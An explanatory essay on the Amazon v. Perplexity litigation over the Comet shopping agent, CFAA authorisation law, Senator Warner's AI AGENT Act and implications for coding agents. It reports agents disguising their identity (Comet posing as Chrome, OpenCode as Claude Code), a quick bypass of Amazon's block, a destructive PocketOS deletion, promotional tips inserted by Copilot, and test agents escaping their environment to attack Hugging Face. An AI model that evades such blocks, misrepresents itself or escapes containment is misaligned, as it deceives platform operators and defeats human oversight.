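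Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Comet Assistant. Amazon's complaint, quoted in Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, accuses Comet of "covertly posing as a human customer" by identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that bypassed it, according to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

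Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently" and must stop using agents in the Amazon store. Amazon sued four days later.

Perplexity's refusal to identify the agent is the hardest part of its conduct to defend. If users had a right to use an agent on Amazon, Perplexity could have labelled the Assistant and challenged any block openly. But Amazon would have blocked the Assistant at once, leaving users without it while the courts decided.

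### Who accesses Amazon's computers

Amazon's original suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and lets the computer's owner sue. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) was a helpful precedent for Amazon. Power, a rival social network, had used Facebook accounts with their owners' permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook.

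Perplexity replied that only its users, not the company itself, accessed Amazon's computers. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute supported Perplexity in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), warning that Amazon's reading of the law could discourage journalism and research.

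On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she thought the agent's access might be illegal even where the user had agreed to it. Her order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect.

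On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes much of the reasoning. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person", so it had to decide whether Perplexity or the user had accessed Amazon. It concluded that the user had, because Perplexity's servers exchanged screenshots and instructions with the user's browser but did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. *Power Ventures* did not settle the question, because the court in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had discussed only whether it was authorised.

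The judges also relied on the rule that courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity break the law. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

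The court found that Perplexity probably did not access Amazon at all, so it did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. It also left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, arguing that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for its agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The Ninth Circuit denied the request on 10 September.

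### Amazon's turn to contract law

The case is back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). That accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how the Assistant communicates, because the August ruling depended on that.

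A contract claim avoids the question of who accessed a computer, but Amazon has to show why Perplexity should be liable for a breach of terms that Amazon's customers accepted. Amazon might argue that Perplexity also accepted the terms, or that it wrongly led customers to break them.

Amazon could more easily enforce the terms against its customers. Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that Amazon may close customers' accounts for using agents in breach of its terms, and that nothing in the court record suggests it has closed any over the Assistant. Amazon has an obvious reason not to, since these customers are buying from it. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, warns that stricter terms could also catch people who don't check whether they have permission to visit a site.

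Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the day before it filed the amended complaint. It told users in a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, and had said at launch that the agent could not see passwords. Amazon did not need a court's permission for the block, because the August ruling limited when it could sue under the CFAA but did not require it to give anyone access.

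The courts have yet to settle whether an agent maker may work around such a block. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant searched a licence plate database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and had only broken a rule about the purposes he could use it for. It compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. Wu argues that Amazon's barrier against Comet was not a gate of this kind, since the customer's password still worked and Amazon rejected only the software she used. But the Court did not decide whether limits other than passwords count as gates.

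### What carries over to coding agents

A coding agent on a developer's laptop works much like the Assistant. It sends her files and test results to a model on another company's servers, receives the next step and carries it out from her computer. If it connects to GitHub with her token, the August ruling suggests that she is the one accessing GitHub.

Many agents, however, run on their makers' servers. The Ninth Circuit left open whether, on different facts, a company's control over its agent could mean that the company itself had gained access. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises agent makers to avoid connecting directly from their own servers. Following that advice could make coding agents less secure. A temporary cloud machine can keep an agent away from a developer's other files and passwords, so it would be odd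 for the law to discourage its use.

Under Wu's proposed test, a court would presume that an agent has the same authorisation as its user while it carries out her task, wherever the agent runs. The presumption would end if the agent's maker used the session for its own purposes. If the recipe developer asked an agent to fix a bug, the agent's maker could read the repository to fix it, but could not copy the company's other code to train a model. A platform would find this limit hard to enforce because it sees the agent's requests but not the developer's instructions.

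The larger difference is that Amazon objected to access it had never approved, while GitHub and AWS issue permissions for programs to use. An agent with its own GitHub App or AWS role has the platform's authorisation from the start, so a dispute would more likely be about what that permission covers or whether the platform has withdrawn it.

| Situation | Likely position after the ruling |
|---|---|
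| An agent on the developer's laptop uses her valid token | She is probably the one accessing the platform |
| An agent on its maker's servers uses her valid token | Unsettled, because the maker's servers contact the platform directly |
| An agent uses a valid token for something its owner never intended | Probably not hacking by the logic of *Van Buren*, though someone may owe compensation |
| An agent maker evades a block after the platform revokes its app | Closer to *Power Ventures*, especially if the maker's servers connect directly |

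The PocketOS deletion resembles the case in the third row. Railway's system accepted a token meant for managing domains, so it did not block access. Computer-access law is little help with such accidents, which depend more on how narrowly the platform lets customers define permissions.

The coding tool most similar to Comet is OpenCode, which falsely identified itself as Claude Code so that people could use their Claude subscriptions with it. In both cases, the customer had a valid account, but the company rejected the customer's choice of software. Anthropic blocked such tools without going to court.

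A shopper can usually authorize an agent to use her own Amazon account, but the recipe company's developer cannot authorize an agent that the company's administrator has forbidden, because she does not have that authority herself.

### Senator Warner's bill

Congress could settle the question. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit's ruling. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would give users a "right of delegation", allowing them to appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, manage posts or change account settings on a covered platform, on the same terms as the users themselves.

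A discussion draft that Senator Warner released in June would cover platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers, according to *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026). A covered platform would have to provide an interface for outside AI agents on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and could not give its own agent better access.

The bill would not protect an agent that, like Comet, operates the user's own browser. It is written for agents that use a separate channel, where the platform can recognise them, apply security requirements and revoke access when it has good reason. The platform would report each refusal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which could review it.

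In return for access, agent providers would owe their users duties like those of a lawyer or a trustee. Providers could not benefit themselves at a user's expense, ignore her instructions or use her data for advertising. They would also have to protect that data, act with reasonable care and keep records of the agent's actions as they happened. Users could not sign these duties away. Platforms would owe the same duties when they provided their own agents, so Amazon would have to make sure that Alexa served the interests of customers who shopped through it.

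Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the interfaces, and the agency could remove those that broke the rules. The FTC could count each affected user separately, so fines could be large. Independent bodies could certify that an agent complied, and courts would then presume compliance unless someone proved otherwise.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, would identify open protocols, or develop them where none exist. These would let a user grant and withdraw limited permission, let a platform verify an agent's identity and registration, and record the agent's actions so that others could check them. Access tokens already do some of this, but only for one service at a time. A shared standard could let GitHub and AWS recognise the same agent, much as Chaffer proposes with "Know Your Agent" rules modelled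 on banks' identity checks.

A duty of loyalty would be harder to enforce than a registration requirement. Goodman points out that an agent has to infer much of what its user wants, so a mistake may look the same as favouritism. Investigators also can't rely on an agent's account of its reasons. The duty would work best against plain conflicts of interest. For example, if it had applied to coding agents, it might have stopped Copilot from adding promotional tips to developers' pull requests.

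The bill probably wouldn't apply to most coding agents, since it is aimed at consumers and shopping. A lawyer could argue that code on GitHub is user-generated content, which the bill does cover, but AWS's business customers seem much further from its purpose. The bill also doesn't specify who pays when an authorised agent makes a mistake, a question relevant to PocketOS and Railway.

The bill was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, although a senator could reintroduce it.

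### A right of access or a right to refuse

Supporters of access base their case on the user's freedom to choose who helps her. *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (Rinehart, 2026) describes a proposal by Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas for a right to use an agent on four conditions. The agent would have to work through the user's own browser and login, act only at her direction, identify itself, and collect no more data than the transaction needs. Comet seems to have met the first two conditions but failed the third.

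Rinehart objects that a person who helps someone shop is slow, while a user can run many copies of an agent at once, which may overload a platform built for people. This is a good argument for limiting volume but a weaker one for a ban, and GitHub already limits apps' requests and outsiders' pull requests. Cost is also less of a problem for a cloud provider that charges for what an agent uses than for a website funded by advertising. Amazon complained that it had to filter out ad views that Comet generated and no human saw.

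Platforms have a stronger argument in security, because an attacker who hijacks an agent can act in every account it has access to. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents carried out the attack. A right of access would not have covered them, because nobody had authorised them to enter, but the attack shows how much damage agents can do together. Supporters of access can reply that registration and narrow permissions would make legitimate agents easier to distinguish from hostile ones. Rinehart thinks it is too early to require platforms to give agents access, because nobody yet understands these risks well enough to write the security standards.

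Amazon also claims a right to choose its business partners. Its spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But the shopper already has an Amazon account and is asking only to use it through different software. The comparison fits better where an agent maker wants to build its own service on the platform. Amazon's position is also awkward because, as Wu points out, its "Buy for Me" feature makes purchases on other retailers' sites.

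There is reason to distrust a platform that refuses access to an agent, since the agent may replace the platform's own product or ignore the advertising on its pages. Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, extends this argument to coding agents. He argues that people will soon be able to generate their own software cheaply, but that it will be of little use if platforms deny it their data. He cites Salesforce, which changed its terms to keep the search company Glean from using data in Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat service. Boulos works for Imbue, which makes tools for AI agents, so he has an interest in open access.

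Rinehart would rather let companies experiment. eBay bans agents that buy for users, but most retailers have not followed it. Shopify allows them if a person reviews the purchase, and Google has developed a shared protocol with several large retailers. Negotiating access this way lets platforms avoid rebuilding their systems around a standard that may soon be obsolete. It suits large agent makers better than small ones, which have less to offer a platform in return.
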